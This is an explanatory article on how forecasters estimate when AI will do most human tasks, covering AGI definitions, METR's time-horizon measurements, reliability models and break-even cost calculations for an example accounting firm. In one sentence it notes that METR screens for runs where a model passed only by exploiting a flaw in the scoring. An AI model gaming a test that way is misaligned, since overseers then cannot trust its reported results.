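# Methods for forecasting when AI will be able to do most tasks

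## What is being forecast

Researchers, companies and governments try to estimate when artificial intelligence (AI) will be able to do most of the work that people do. Many of them call that point artificial general intelligence (AGI), and they usually give their estimate as a year. These estimates differ by decades, partly because forecasters disagree about how fast the technology is improving and partly because they use the same name for different events.

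*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review of the field for the research organization RAND, lists eight definitions of artificial general intelligence (AGI) in current use. Under one definition, AGI arrives when machines match a typical human in most professions. Under another, they have to match the best professionals at virtually every cognitive task. Two people using different definitions could therefore forecast different dates for AGI even if they agreed about everything AI systems will do over the next ten years.

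### Tasks, occupations and use

A task is a piece of work with a result that someone can judge, such as reconciling a bank statement or replacing a leaking valve. An occupation is the set of tasks that an employer pays one person to handle, together with the duties that connect them, such as deciding what to do next and answering for mistakes. A firm might still need an accountant even if an AI system could do nine tenths of the accountant's tasks. A forecast that AI will do most tasks is therefore weaker than a forecast that it will do most jobs, and the expected date for jobs should be later.

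AI may also be able to do a task before it is used for it. Sarma and colleagues distinguish three points in time: when a capability first exists, probably inside the company that developed it; when firms build it into their work; and when its effects show up in productivity or employment. American factories took two to four decades to turn electrification into productivity gains across whole sectors, but the gaps can be short, at least for software. ChatGPT had 100 million users within two months of its launch.

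Price alone can keep people from using a capable system. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) describes a test of o3, then OpenAI's newest model, on a set of visual puzzles, where o3 solved about three quarters of them at roughly $27 per puzzle. ARC Prize, the foundation behind the puzzles, had paid people about $5 per puzzle. The model could do most of the tasks, but at that price nobody who needed many of them done had a reason to use it.

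Forecasts also differ in whether they include physical work. Most measurements of AI at work cover only tks that a person could do at a computer, and so do some definitions of AGI. For instance, the definition that requires AI to perform at the level of top professionals amounts to automating nearly all cognitive work that people could do remotely. A forecaster who uses that definition can estimate a date without predicting progress in robotics, unlike one who means all human work, including nursing and roofing.

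### Success rate, coverage and the human baseline

The success rate is the probability that an AI system completes a given task acceptably, so it depends on what someone decides is acceptable. Fortune's *MIT finds AI mostly produces minimally sufficient work* (2026) describes a study by researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) in which 41 language models attempted more than 11,000 mostly text-based tasks from job roles listed by the US Labor Department. People with experience in those jobs graded the results from 1 to 9, where 7 meant "minimally sufficient", or useful without edits. By late 2025, the models scored at least 7 on roughly 65% of tasks, but Fortune reports that they still fell short of higher standards.

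Task coverage is the share of a stated set of human tasks that an AI system can do to an acceptable standard. It is easy to confuse with the average success rate, but two systems with the same average can differ in coverage. For example, an accounting firm's work might divide equally into ten kinds of task, and two AI systems might each get 60% of it right. The first succeeds 60% of the time at every kind of task, while the second always succeeds at six kinds and always fails at the other four. If the firm counts a kind of task as covered only when the AI gets it right at least 95% of the time, the first system covers nothing and the second covers 60%, so the firm could hand over six kinds of task to the second system.

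People make mistakes too, so forecasters often set the bar at a human baseline, meaning how well people do on the same tasks under the same conditions. That baseline depends a good deal on which people are used. ARC-AGI-2, for example, is a test in which the solver works out a hidden rule from a few examples made of colored grids. In an interview in Scientific American's *AI's Achilles Heel*, one of the test's makers said that 400 people had taken it and scored 66% on average, but that the pooled answers of five to ten people would include a correct one for every question. An AI that scored 80% would therefore do better than the average person but worse than such a group.

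The successor test, ARC-AGI-3, consists of small video games without instructions, and the score depends on how few moves the player needs. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* explains that the foundation tried the games on about 500 members of the public and set the baseline for each level at the median number of moves among the players who completed it. Because this excludes players who gave up, the baseline is a somewhat higher bar than the performance of the public at large.

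*The Relativity of AGI* (2026) argues from difficulties of this kind that "human-level" has, in principle, no exact meaning, because there is no agreed distribution of human tasks and no agreed way of adding up abilities. That seems right, and it is a fair objection to anyone who predicts human-level AI without defining it further. It has much less force against a forecaster who publishes a list of tasks and says which people the AI has to match, although the forecast then holds only for that list.

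Transformative AI means AI whose wide use would change the economy on the scale of the industrial revolution. Forecasters often quantify this, for example as a tenfold acceleration of economic growth. AI that is able to do most tasks might not have this effect, since firms may be slow to adopt it, while automating scientific research and little else might be enough.

### Measure, threshold, trend

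Any forecast of this kind has three parts, even if its author doesn't state them. The measure is a quantity that tracks what AI can do. The threshold is the value of the measure at which the forecaster will say the event has happened. The trend is the path the forecaster expects the measure to follow from today's value to the threshold.

Suppose the accounting firm keeps a record of 1,000 tasks from an ordinary month. In January 2026 it gives them all to an AI model, and its accountants accept 600 of the results. The failure rate is 40%. The partners decide that they would use the AI for everything once it gets 95% right, so their threshold is a failure rate of 5%. Looking back at older models, they reckon that the failure rate halves every two years. Going from 40 to 20 to 10 to 5 takes three halvings, which is six years, and the partners write down 2032. In general:

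years to threshold = h × log2(f0 / f1)

Here h is the halving time, f0 is the failure rate today and f1 is the failure rate at the threshold.

If the partners require 99% instead, the same formula gives a little over ten and a half years, or 2036. If they stay with 95% but the accountants grade more harshly, accepting only 200 of the original results, the date is 2034. Neither change involves a new fact about the AI. A new fact about the trend matters just as much. If the failure rate halves every year, the original forecast moves up to 2029.

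MIT Sloan, the university's business school, reports that the failure rate in the MIT study halves every 2.2 to 2.8 years. The researchers expect success rates of 88% to 97% at the minimally sufficient level on most text-based tasks by 2030. Starting from a failure rate of 35% at the end of 2025, the formula gives about 13% at the start of 2030 with the slower halving time and about 10% with the faster one, which roughly matches the lower end of the expected success rates. The upper end presumably applies to tasks on which the models already did better than average. Whether an 88% success rate means that "AI can do most tasks" depends on the threshold chosen, which more grading can't determine.

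The research group Epoch AI has also published doubts about the other two parts. Its *How close is AI to taking my job?* (2026) argues that tests built from job tasks are a poor guide to when AI can do the job, even GDPval, an expensive test of realistic work that OpenAI built with hundreds of experts. Epoch AI's *What AI can currently do is not the story* argues that extrapolating the trend works best for tasks that AI already does at some minimal level. Extrapolation works badly for tasks that AI cannot do at all, so forecasters who rely on it will tend to underestimate future progress. For example, the accounting firm's halving rule describes how many tasks fail but not which ones. If the last hundred failures all come from a single missing ability, they may all disappear in one year or remain for ten.

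Other methods of forecasting when AGI will arrive also involve a trend in some measure and a threshold it must reach. In compute-based models, the measure is the computing power available for training AI, and the threshold is an estimate of how much AGI would require. The best known, Ajeya Cotra's 2020 Biological Anchors report, based its threshold on the human brain and evolution. Expert surveys and forecasting platforms such as Metaculus specify the threshold by defining the milestone or setting criteria for resolving the question, and leave respondents to judge the trend.

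Sarma and colleagues find that the dates from all these sources have moved earlier. Cotra's median went from about 2050 to about 2040 within two years, and Epoch AI's Direct Approach, a compute-based model that does not rely on comparisons with the brain, gave about 2033 in March 2026. The Metaculus median fell from about 2070 in 2020 to about 2033 in early 2026, though its criteria are less demanding than many definitions of AGI. The median in a large survey of AI researchers fell from 2060 in 2022 to 2047 in 2023. Daniel Kokotajlo, lead author of the scenario *AI 2027*, moved in the other direction in late 2025, from about 2027 to about 2030. The agreement among forecasters has some value as evidence, but perhaps less than it appears, because they read one another and nobody has a track record of predicting AGI, which has not happened yet.

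### Typical tasks and hand-picked tasks

One option is to forecast when AI will do the typical job well enough and at a lower price than a person. This kind of forecast is a reliability-based estimate, where reliability means a high and repeatable success rate. It uses average-case performance, which is the AI's success rate on tasks drawn at random from ordinary work. If task i makes up a share w_i of the work and the AI succeeds at it with probability p_i, average-case performance is the sum of w_i × p_i over all the tasks, so rare tasks have almost no effect on it. *AI's Reliability Gap*, an opinion essay, criticizes most analysts for focusing on AI's peak performance, meaning what it can do even if inconsistently, when adoption depends at least as much on its average performance.

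The rival approach is to ask whether anyone can still find a question that people can answer and AI can't. ARC Prize wrote in its post on o3 that AGI will have arrived when making tasks that are easy for regular people but hard for AI becomes "simply impossible." A forecast of when that will happen is an adversarial estimate. It depends on worst-case performance, the lowest p_i among all the tasks that people can do. It doesn't use the weights w_i, so a failure that no employer would encounter counts as much as a failure at payroll.

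The two standards can rank the same systems in opposite orders. The patchy accounting system covers 60% of the firm's work but has a worst-case success rate of zero, while the steady system covers none of the work but has a worst-case success rate of 60%.

They also give different dates on the same trend. When the firm's AI reaches 95% in 2032, it still fails 50 of the 1,000 tasks. A partner who picks tasks at random will find a failure about once in twenty tries, while a partner who knows which kinds of task the AI fails can pick one on the first try. If failures keep halving at the same rate, the AI will not be down to a single failure until 2043, eleven years after the firm began using it for everything. Even that date is too early for the adversarial question, because a person looking for failures can invent tasks that aren't on the list.

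Something like this has happened with ARC-AGI-3. According to the ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the best AI systems scored below 1% in March 2026. By September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the foundation's standard software and 99.9% with software that lets the model keep its own reasoning from one step to the next. In the second setup, it needed fewer moves than the human baseline on 96% of levels. ARC Prize still declined to call Astra AGI because the games have fixed rules and closed goals, unlike the real world. It is looking into what the next tests should measure.

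In a sense this moves the goalposts, and *ARC-AGI-3* calls the gap between AI and people "definitionally a moving target." But the adversarial question has always been whether people could write another test once AI beat the current one. No score can therefore mark the threshold. Somebody has to try to write the next test and fail, and it is unclear how many failed attempts should count as proof that it cannot be done.

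Average-case testing can also miss rare failures. If an AI fails at one task in a thousand, a random sample of 100 tasks will contain no failures about 90% of the time. Missing the problem may be harmless if the failure is a clumsy sentence, but less so if it is a payment to the wrong account, and both lower the average success rate by the same amount.

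## How success rates fall as tasks get longer

Most work takes more than one step. Closing a company's books at the end of the month might take an accountant a hundred steps, and an AI system doing the same job can go wrong at any of them. Suppose the system gets each step right with probability s, the steps fail independently of one another, and a single wrong step ruins the result. Then, over n steps:

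success rate on the whole task = s^n

A system that gets 99% of its steps right will complete a 100-step task 37% of the time. At 99.9% per step, it will succeed 90% of the time. To reach the 95% that the accounting firm's partners wanted, it would need to get about 99.95% of its steps right.

The formula also gives the length of task that a system completes half the time, about 0.69 / (1 − s) steps. This is 69 steps if the system gets each step right 99% of the time, and 693 steps at 99.9%. Cutting the error rate per step to a tenth multiplies this length by ten, so an improvement that barely changes results on short tasks can make a large difference on long ones.

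This calculation underestimates the success rate if the system can repair its own mistakes. A system that gets 99% of steps right has a 37% chance of getting through 100 steps without an error. If it also catches and fixes nine tenths of its errors, only one step in a thousand goes wrong for good, and its success rate over 100 steps rises to 90%, the same as if it had made a tenth as many errors.

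### The march of nines

Andrej Karpathy, who used to run Tesla's self-driving software team, argued in a 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that these improvements come slowly. He said that a demonstration that works 90% of the time has only its first nine, and that each further nine (99%, then 99.9%, and so on) takes about as much work as the one before. He estimated that Tesla got through two or three nines in his five years there.

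At that pace, each nine takes roughly two years, so a system that works 90% of the time today would need about six more years to reach 99.99%. Karpathy's rule is the accounting firm's halving rule in different units, because a nine is a tenfold cut in failures, or 3.3 halvings. In the MIT study of job tasks, the failure rate halves every 2.2 to 2.8 years, so a nine would take seven to nine years.

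Forecasters can therefore get a date from this argument only if they know how much work goes in each year, and companies that keep increasing their effort should add nines of reliability faster than Tesla did. The date also depends on how many nines the job needs. A robotaxi needs many, while a first draft of a memo may need none, because the break-even success rate, above which AI costs less than a person even counting errors, varies widely between tasks. If the argument is right, forecasters can't infer when AI will be dependable from an impressive demonstration alone.

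### From t-AGI to the time horizon

If longer tasks are harder for AI, the length of the tasks it can handle might serve as a measure of progress. Richard Ngo, then a researcher at OpenAI, proposed something like this in *Clarifying and predicting AGI* (2023). He defined a t-AGI as a system that beats most human experts at most kinds of mental work when the experts get time t for each task. A one-second AGI would have to beat people at recognizing objects or judging whether a sentence is grammatical. A one-hour AGI would have to beat them at exams and most tasks in white-collar jobs, and a one-month AGI at supervising large projects or making scientific discoveries. A one-year AGI would have to beat them at basically everything, since people can nearly always break longer projects into parts.

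Ngo thought that the systems of 2023 were one-second AGIs and close to one-minute AGIs. In the comments under his post, he made a "very haphazard" guess that t would grow tenfold every year and a half, or double about every five months. Daniel Kokotajlo replied that growth would start slower and then speed up, partly because systems good at half-hour tasks would start to automate AI research. Another commenter doubted that length was the right measure. He argued that summarizing an enormous book and designing a new kind of laser sensor might each take a person a month, but only the summary was within reach of language models.

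METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that evaluates AI systems, made the idea measurable by narrowing it. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) defines a model's 50% time horizon as the length, in human working time, of tasks it completes with a 50% success rate. The model only has to finish a task acceptably, not beat an expert. The tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, where a program can check the answer.

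METR describes its procedure in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the page where it publishes its results. It pays skilled professionals, with about five years of experience on average, to do the tasks as quickly as they can. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the successful participants' times, so if one person needs an hour and another needs four, it counts as a two-hour task. METR then has the AI model attempt each task six times and checks for runs that passed only because the model exploited a flaw in the scoring.

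Finally, METR fits a logistic curve, which falls smoothly from 100% to 0%, to the model's successes and failures against the logarithm of task length. One way to write it is:

success rate at length t = 1 / (1 + (t / T50)^b)

Here T50 is the 50% time horizon and b sets how steeply success falls. The 80% horizon is the length at which the same curve passes through 80%, or T50 / 4^(1/b). That is a quarter of the 50% horizon if b is 1 and a sixteenth if b is 0.5.

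A two-hour horizon refers to how long the tasks take a person, not how long the AI works. The AI is usually several times faster than a person on tasks it completes. A two-hour horizon also doesn't mean that the AI can replace two hours of an experienced employee's day, because the people METR times are new to the project, and METR notes that they probably take longer than someone who already knows the code.

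### Values and doubling times

In January 2026, METR (2026) recalculated its estimates with a larger set of 228 tasks. The table gives some of the results and a later figure for Claude Opus 4.6 that the journalist Timothy Lee quotes in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (2026).

| Model | 50% time horizon | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 3.5 min | 2 to 7 min |
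| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 1 h | 32 min to 1 h 46 min |
| o3 | 2 h 1 min | 1 h 14 min to 3 h 21 min |
| GPT-5 | 3 h 34 min | 1 h 57 min to 8 h |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 h 20 min | 2 h 50 min to 12 h 9 min |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | about 12 h | 5 to 66 h |

The values in the first five rows predate March 2026, when METR corrected a mistake in how it fitted the curves.

The horizon's doubling time depends on the start date and the set of tasks. METR gets 196 days since 2019, 131 days since 2023 and 89 days since 2024. With the old set of 170 tasks, the doubling time since 2024 was 109 days, and GPT-5's horizon was 2 hours 18 minutes rather than 3 hours 34 minutes. The essay *METR Time Horizons* puts recent growth at tenfold a year, up from threefold before 2024, and predicts a slowdown in 2026 or 2027, once companies can no longer increase spending on reinforcement learning (training by trial and error)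 so quickly. In terms of chained steps, tenfold growth means the success rate per step gains one more nine each year (from 99% to 99.9%, for example), about twice the rate Karpathy saw at Tesla.

The horizon estimates became less reliable as the models improved, because METR was running out of tasks that the models failed. It needs such tasks to find the length at which a model succeeds half the time. The January set had only 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on just five of those, relying on estimates for the rest. *How to game the METR plot* argues that the older set had a related problem. That set had only 14 tasks in the range of lengths that mattered most at the time, so one or two extra successes could raise a model's horizon considerably.

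When METR added Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its existing tasks. The interval for Claude Opus 4.6, for example, runs from 5 hours to 66, a span of 3.7 doublings, or about a year of progress at recent rates. As Lee points out, an interval this wide makes it hard to tell whether the jump in early 2026 was an acceleration or noise.

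METR has since added longer tasks. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues published the new results in November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026). Relying on reporting by The Information, Faisal writes in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (2026) that GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a work week, and that the horizon is doubling every 3.6 months.

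A forecaster might set the threshold at tasks that take a person a working year, or 2,000 hours. That is 5.6 doublings from a starting point of 40 hours in November 2026. AI would reach the threshold in the middle of 2028 if the doubling time is 3.6 months, and at the end of 2029 if it is 196 days. That year and a half is a modest difference given how much people argue about the doubling time. The AI Futures Project extrapolates in the same way to forecast its automated coder, the point at which an AI company would rather lose its human programmers than its AI ones. But a 50% success rate isn't good enough for most work, and requiring a higher one delays the date by more than one might expect.

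### Does success have a half-life?

The philosopher Toby Ord proposed a simple way to get from the 50% horizon to any other in *Is there a Half-Life for the Success Rates of AI Agents?* (2025). His model is the chain of steps with minutes in place of steps. If the AI runs the same risk of a fatal error in every minute of the task, a constant hazard, then its success rate halves with each further stretch of the same length:

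success rate at length t = 2^(−t / T50)

An AI with a 50% horizon of one hour would succeed at a quarter of two-hour tasks and an eighth of three-hour tasks. The 80% horizon would always be 0.32 times the 50% horizon, the 90% horizon about a seventh of it, and the 99% horizon 1/69 of it.

The model is attractive because it explains why long tasks are hard with a single number. It also makes a testable prediction. Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes on METR's older set of tasks. Ord's ratio predicts an 80% horizon of 93 minutes, but METR's figure was 27 minutes. The ratio's predictions were closer for earlier AI models. In *tdko's Shortform* (2025), a LessWrong user called tdo lists METR's numbers for o3 and GPT-5. o3 had a 50% horizon of 92 minutes, which gives a predicted 80% horizon of 30 minutes, compared with the reported 20. GPT-5 had a 50% horizon of 137 minutes,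 which gives a prediction of 44 minutes, compared with the reported 25.

METR reads both horizons off the same fitted curve, so the 80% figure is not a separate measurement, but this can't explain the gap. A logistic curve with the same 50% horizon as Ord's curve, and the same slope at that point, would put the 80% horizon at 0.37 of the 50% horizon. For Claude Opus 4.5, the ratio was 0.09.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) allows a second test that doesn't use METR's curve. It reports how often the company's coding agents complete real internal research tasks. In October, they succeeded at an estimated 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours and 35% of tasks that would take four to eight. Under a constant hazard, doubling a task's length squares the success rate, so the rate for the longer tasks should have been about 21%. In March, the agents succeeded at 23% of the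 shorter tasks and 13% of the longer ones, where a constant hazard predicts 5%. The bands are wide and the lengths are estimates, but in both months success fell much less on the longer tasks than a constant hazard predicts.

The most likely explanation is that some tasks are harder for AI than others of the same length. METR reports that on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. If each attempt had a 50% chance of success, GPT-5 would have succeeded six times out of six on fewer than 2% of the tasks. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (2026) makes the same point in a footnote. The 50% horizon mostly reflects differences between tasks, so it is a bit odd to call it a measure of reliability.

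Differences of this kind can push the ratio below 0.32 even if Ord is right about every task. If half of all tasks have a half-life of 30 minutes and the other half have a half-life of ten hours, the average success rate falls to 80% at about 20 minutes, because the AI already fails many of the hard tasks. It doesn't fall to 50% until about 97 minutes, because the AI still completes most of the easy ones. The ratio of those two times is 0.21, close to what METR found for o3.

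A forecaster who wants to keep Ord's approach can let the hazard fall as tasks get longer. The standard tool for this is the Weibull curve, which adds one parameter:

success rate at length t = 2^(−(t / T50)^k)

The Weibull curve is the same as Ord's model when k is 1, but k has to be about 0.48 to match Claude Opus 4.5's two horizons. METR's logistic curve can also match them, but these two curves agree only where there are data. For Claude's 99% horizon, Ord's model gives four minutes, the logistic curve about seven seconds and the Weibull curve between two and three seconds.

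The choice of model greatly affects forecast dates. Under Ord's model, the 99% horizon must double 6.1 times to reach the present 50% horizon, which takes 22 months if it doubles every 3.6 months. Under the logistic curve, it must double 11.3 times, which takes about 41 months. Both estimates assume that horizons at every success rate grow at the same pace. METR expects this because its 50% and 80% horizons have risen at similar rates, but it doesn't publish a 99% horizon. Measuring one would take many more tasks, most of them very short, and the result would be sensitive to flaws in the tasks. If one task in a hundred has a scoring error that rejects correct answers, even a perfect AI can't score above 99%.

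### The same model on different tasks

The choice of tasks can matter even more than the choice of curve. A post from Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit, looks at large software projects that are easy and cheap to check and don't require new ideas, such as writing a faster replacement for an existing program. It estimates that AI's 50% horizon on these projects is around 20 times longer than on METR's tasks, though its author had expected it to be about four times longer. The estimate put the 50% horizon between a month and several years in March 2026, and the horizon at a 90% success rate was much shorter.

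The reason is that the AI can fix its mistakes on a project like this. It can write a set of tests, run its program against them, fix what fails and repeat. A bad decision delays the project but rarely makes it fail. Redwood Research also argues that easy checking helps in a second way, because AI companies can use the same tests to train the model.

These numbers are one researcher's tentative estimate, based on demonstrations and his own experiments. In two of the experiments, he had AI agents work on software projects that would take 3 to 30 person-years. The agents completed what looked to him like 3 to 12 months of useful work, though the code was low quality. On an AI research problem that depended on finding good ideas, they made a few days to a little over a week of progress.

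Results on tasks from inside AI companies point the other way. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the writer Ramez Naam calculates from the companies' own data that AI succeeds 80% of the time on tasks of about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. The OpenAI figure includes an upward adjustment for tasks that were ambiguous or impossible. Benchmark-based estimates are 41 and 33 times longer, respectively. Part of the gap comes from whose time is measured, since a specialist may be up to ten times faster than the generally skilled programmer on whom METR bases its task lengths. If both horizons grew equally fast, a 33-fold gap would amount to only five doublings, or about 15 months at the fastest rate. But Naam finds that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the benchmark trend predicted. If so, adding a fixed delay to the benchmark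 date won't give the right date.

Even within OpenAI, success rates vary widely by the kind of task. Its agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs but only 25% of the time at writing code for the systems that run its models.

METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) covers areas beyond software, such as self-driving and using a computer through its screen. METR reports that time horizons in these areas follow similar exponential trends but at different levels, and it expects horizons across all economically valuable work to range over several orders of magnitude. A forecast for most human tasks would therefore need a separate time horizon for each kind of work.

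Some critics think we can learn very little about work in general from the measurements. Nathan Witkin's *Against the METR graph* lists ways METR's tasks differ from real ones, most of which METR itself had pointed out. In METR's tasks, a program scores every answer, nobody else is involved, and mistakes seldom have serious consequences. Witkin also objects that METR timed a small and unrepresentative group of people. These are good reasons not to treat the horizon as the number of working hours AI can take over. They are weaker reasons to ignore the trend, which would be misleading only if progress on tidy tasks did not carry over to messy ones.

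Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's November update added tasks that call for judgment. In one, models had to design new tests of AI, and METR's staff considered none of them useful. In another, models graded philosophical arguments and did worse than people. So a model that can do a week of programming may still be unable to do a much shorter task whose quality only an expert can judge.

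### Estimating task length without timing people

Timing skilled people is slow and expensive, which is one reason METR has so few long tasks. Liu, Gala and colleagues (2026), in *BRIDGE*, propose to work out the length of a task from how AI models do on it. They borrow a method that psychologists developed for school tests, in which the probability that model j solves task i depends on the gap between the model's ability and the task's difficulty:

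probability of success = 1 / (1 + e^(−a_i × (θ_j − b_i)))

Here θ_j is the model's ability, b_i is the task's difficulty, and a_i measures how sharply the task separates strong models from weak ones. When ability equals difficulty, the model has a 50% chance of solving the task. A computer estimates all these numbers at once from a large table of which models solved which tasks, even if about half the table is empty.

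The difficulties have no units, so Liu and colleagues compare them with METR's human times for 170 tasks. The logarithm of human time rises in a nearly straight line with difficulty, and difficulty accounts for 81% of the variation in it. Each extra point of difficulty corresponds to 2.26 times as much human time. Liu and colleagues use this relationship to estimate how long people would take on tasks that nobody has timed. For a set of security puzzles with known human times, 92% of the estimates were within a factor of two of the real figure.

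Liu and colleagues find that the best models in their data have a 50% horizon of about two hours and an 80% horizon of less than one hour. They also find that the 50% horizon doubles roughly every six months. These results are only partly independent of METR's, because they use METR's timings to set the scale and include METR's tasks in the data. Liu and colleagues nonetheless present them as independent support for METR's trend.

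The method also assumes that whatever is hard for AI takes people a long time, which limits its use for forecasting. If every model fails a puzzle that people solve in a minute, the method will estimate that the puzzle takes people hours. BRIDGE can make it cheaper to track progress on tasks where AI difficulty rises with human time, but it can't identify the tasks where it doesn't.

### Success rate and consistency

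A time horizon also doesn't measure whether a model that has succeeded at a task once will succeed again. The two AI systems at the accounting firm both got 60% of the work right. If the firm runs each task five times, the patchy system will get all five runs right for 60% of tasks, but the steady system will do so for only about 8%, because it has a 60% chance on each run and 0.6^5 is about 0.08.

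Researchers at Princeton University have tried to measure such differences directly. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026), Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues define twelve measures separate from accuracy, the average success rate. Some concern consistency, meaning whether repeated runs of the same task give the same result. Others concern robustness, such as whether the AI still succeeds when someone rewords the instructions, and predictability, which includes whether its stated confidence matches how often it is right. The paper also covers safety, meaning how much damage the failures do.

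In tests of 14 models on two sets of tasks, recent gains in accuracy had brought only small improvements in reliability. This is a reason not to assume that models will automatically become dependable as their time horizons grow. It is still consistent with METR's trend, because a model can learn to do many new tasks some of the time without becoming dependable at any of them.

Predictability may be the most valuable of these properties to an employer. Suppose an AI gets 90 of 100 invoices right but doesn't flag which ten are wrong. Somebody then has to check all 100. If another AI also gets 90 right but flags 15 as doubtful, including all ten errors, a person only has to check those 15. A forecast based only on success rates would treat the two systems as equally close to taking over the work.

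## When AI becomes cheaper than the worker

AI can be worth using even if it succeeds less often than a person, as long as the work is still cheaper after the employer pays for the checks, repairs and damage that its mistakes cause. The break-even success rate may be 25% for one job and 98% for another, mainly because mistakes in the first job are cheap to catch, while missing one in the second is expensive.

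### Two jobs at the same firm

Suppose the accounting firm pays a junior accountant $100 to write a report for a client. An AI model can attempt the report for $5, and a partner can tell for $20 worth of time whether the attempt is good enough. If it isn't, the junior writes the report after all. Let a be the price of the AI's attempt, r the price of checking it, w the price of a person doing the task, and p the AI's success rate. Then:

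average cost with AI = a + r + (1 − p) × w

This is less than w when:

p > (a + r) / w

With the firm's prices, the break-even success rate is 25%. At that rate, the firm spends $100 on four attempts and their checks, and saves $100 on the one good report. Above that rate, the firm saves p − (a + r)/w of the wage. An AI that gets 60% of reports right saves 35%, and one that never fails saves only 75%, because the firm still pays for each attempt and for the partner to check it.

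The firm also pays its clients' suppliers. A person does a batch of payments for $100 and gets it right 99% of the time. Nobody looks at the batch again, and a wrong one costs the firm $10,000 on average. Let q be the person's success rate and d the damage from an uncaught error. The AI costs a + (1 − p) × d, the person costs w + (1 − q) × d, and AI pays when:

p > q − (w − a) / d

This comes to about 98%. The AI can be worse than the person because it saves $95 in wages, but only slightly worse, because $95 is less than 1% of the damage from a single error. The threshold would be 89.5% if a wrong batch cost $1,000, and 4% if it cost $100.

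An AI that succeeds 60% of the time at both jobs is therefore well past break-even on the reports but far short of it on the payments. To break even on payments, its failure rate has to fall from 40% to just under 2%, or 4.4 halvings. That would take almost nine years if failures halve every two years, and about ten to twelve at the pace of the MIT study. A forecaster who gives a single year for "accounting" has to choose between these jobs or average over them.

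Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* puts AI models at 60% to 90% in tests of tax work, mortgage processing, corporate finance and legal reasoning. That whole range is above the firm's threshold for reports and below its threshold for payments. In *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, a conversation with Ajeya Cotra, the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan similarly said he found AI tools that write research summaries more useful than agents that shop on the web. He thought the consequences of errors explained much of the difference. A bad purchase has already cost money by the time the user notices it, while a bad summary can be discarded.

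### When checking is expensive, slow or imperfect

The break-even success rate is 25% only if checking the report is cheap. If the partner needs $80 worth of time to judge it, the rate rises to 85%. At $95 it reaches 100%, so even an AI that always succeeded would save no money. Checking will usually cost this much when people can judge the work only by doing most of it again. For example, to know whether a summary of a long contract leaves out anything important, someone has to read the contract.

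A slow check can be useless even if it is cheap. A supervisor who reads an AI's answers to customers the next morning will find the mistakes after the customers have acted on them, so the firm pays for checking that does not prevent the damage.

Checkers also miss some failures. Suppose the firm pays $20 a batch to check the AI's payments. A person doing the payments costs the firm $200 a batch on average, from $100 in wages and a 1% chance of $10,000 in damage. If the check catches every failure and a person redoes those batches, the AI breaks even at a success rate of 12.5%. If the check misses one failure in ten, the average failure costs $1,180, and the break-even success rate rises to 85%. Most of the benefit of checking expensive work comes from catching the last few errors, which are presumably the hardest to see.

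With the same numbers, a check costs $20 and saves $8,820 for each failure, so it is worth having as long as the AI fails more than about once in 440 batches. The firm would start using the AI at a success rate of 85% and stop checking its work at 99.8%. The failure rate has to halve six times between those two points, which would take twelve years if it halves every two years. The 98% threshold applies only if no useful check exists.

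### From thresholds to wages

Svanberg, Li and colleagues made an early attempt at this kind of calculation across many occupations in *Beyond AI Exposure* (2024). They studied computer vision, software that recognizes things in images, and compared the cost of a system accurate enough for a task with the wages it would replace. Later research on job tasks, such as *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (2026), cites their paper.

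*Economics of Human and AI Collaboration* (2026) shows how researchers can estimate such costs. It covers more than 420 tasks from O*NET, the US Labor Department's database of occupations, and describes each by how many things a system must recognize and how many categories it must choose between. For example, one task might need 20 simple judgments of whether something is working, while identifying animals for a zoologist might need one judgment among 500 possible species. The study then counts only the time a worker spends looking. ChatGPT supplied the initial estimates for all three quantities, so they are rough.

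A system built for one task has a fixed cost, which the firm must spread over every use. If it costs $200,000 and each inspection saves 50 cents in wages, it has to do 400,000 inspections to pay for itself. A large factory might do that many in a year, while a small workshop never will. A general-purpose model that many firms can rent by the task removes much of this obstacle, though firms still have to connect it to their own systems. Svanberg and colleagues' approach is therefore still useful, but their results come from a period when firms had to pay for accuracy separately for each task.

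### GDPval

In *GDPval*, Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI collected the numbers needed to apply the first formula to office work. They began with the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of US gross domestic product. In each sector, they chose the occupations with the highest total pay among those in which at least 60% of the work is digital. Workers in the resulting 44 occupations, which include lawyers, nurses and accountants, together earn $3 trillion a year.

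OpenAI then recruited professionals with an average of 14 years of experience to turn their own work into tasks. Each task has a request, often with files attached, and a finished product such as a spreadsheet, a slide deck or a legal memo. Every task went through at least three human reviews. The full set has 1,320 tasks, of which OpenAI published 220.

For those 220, other professionals from the same occupation compared the AI's product with the human expert's without being told which was which. Each comparison took more than an hour on average. The blinding was imperfect, since the models' work had recognizable traits and xAI's Grok occasionally included its own name. Pairs of graders agreed 71% of the time.

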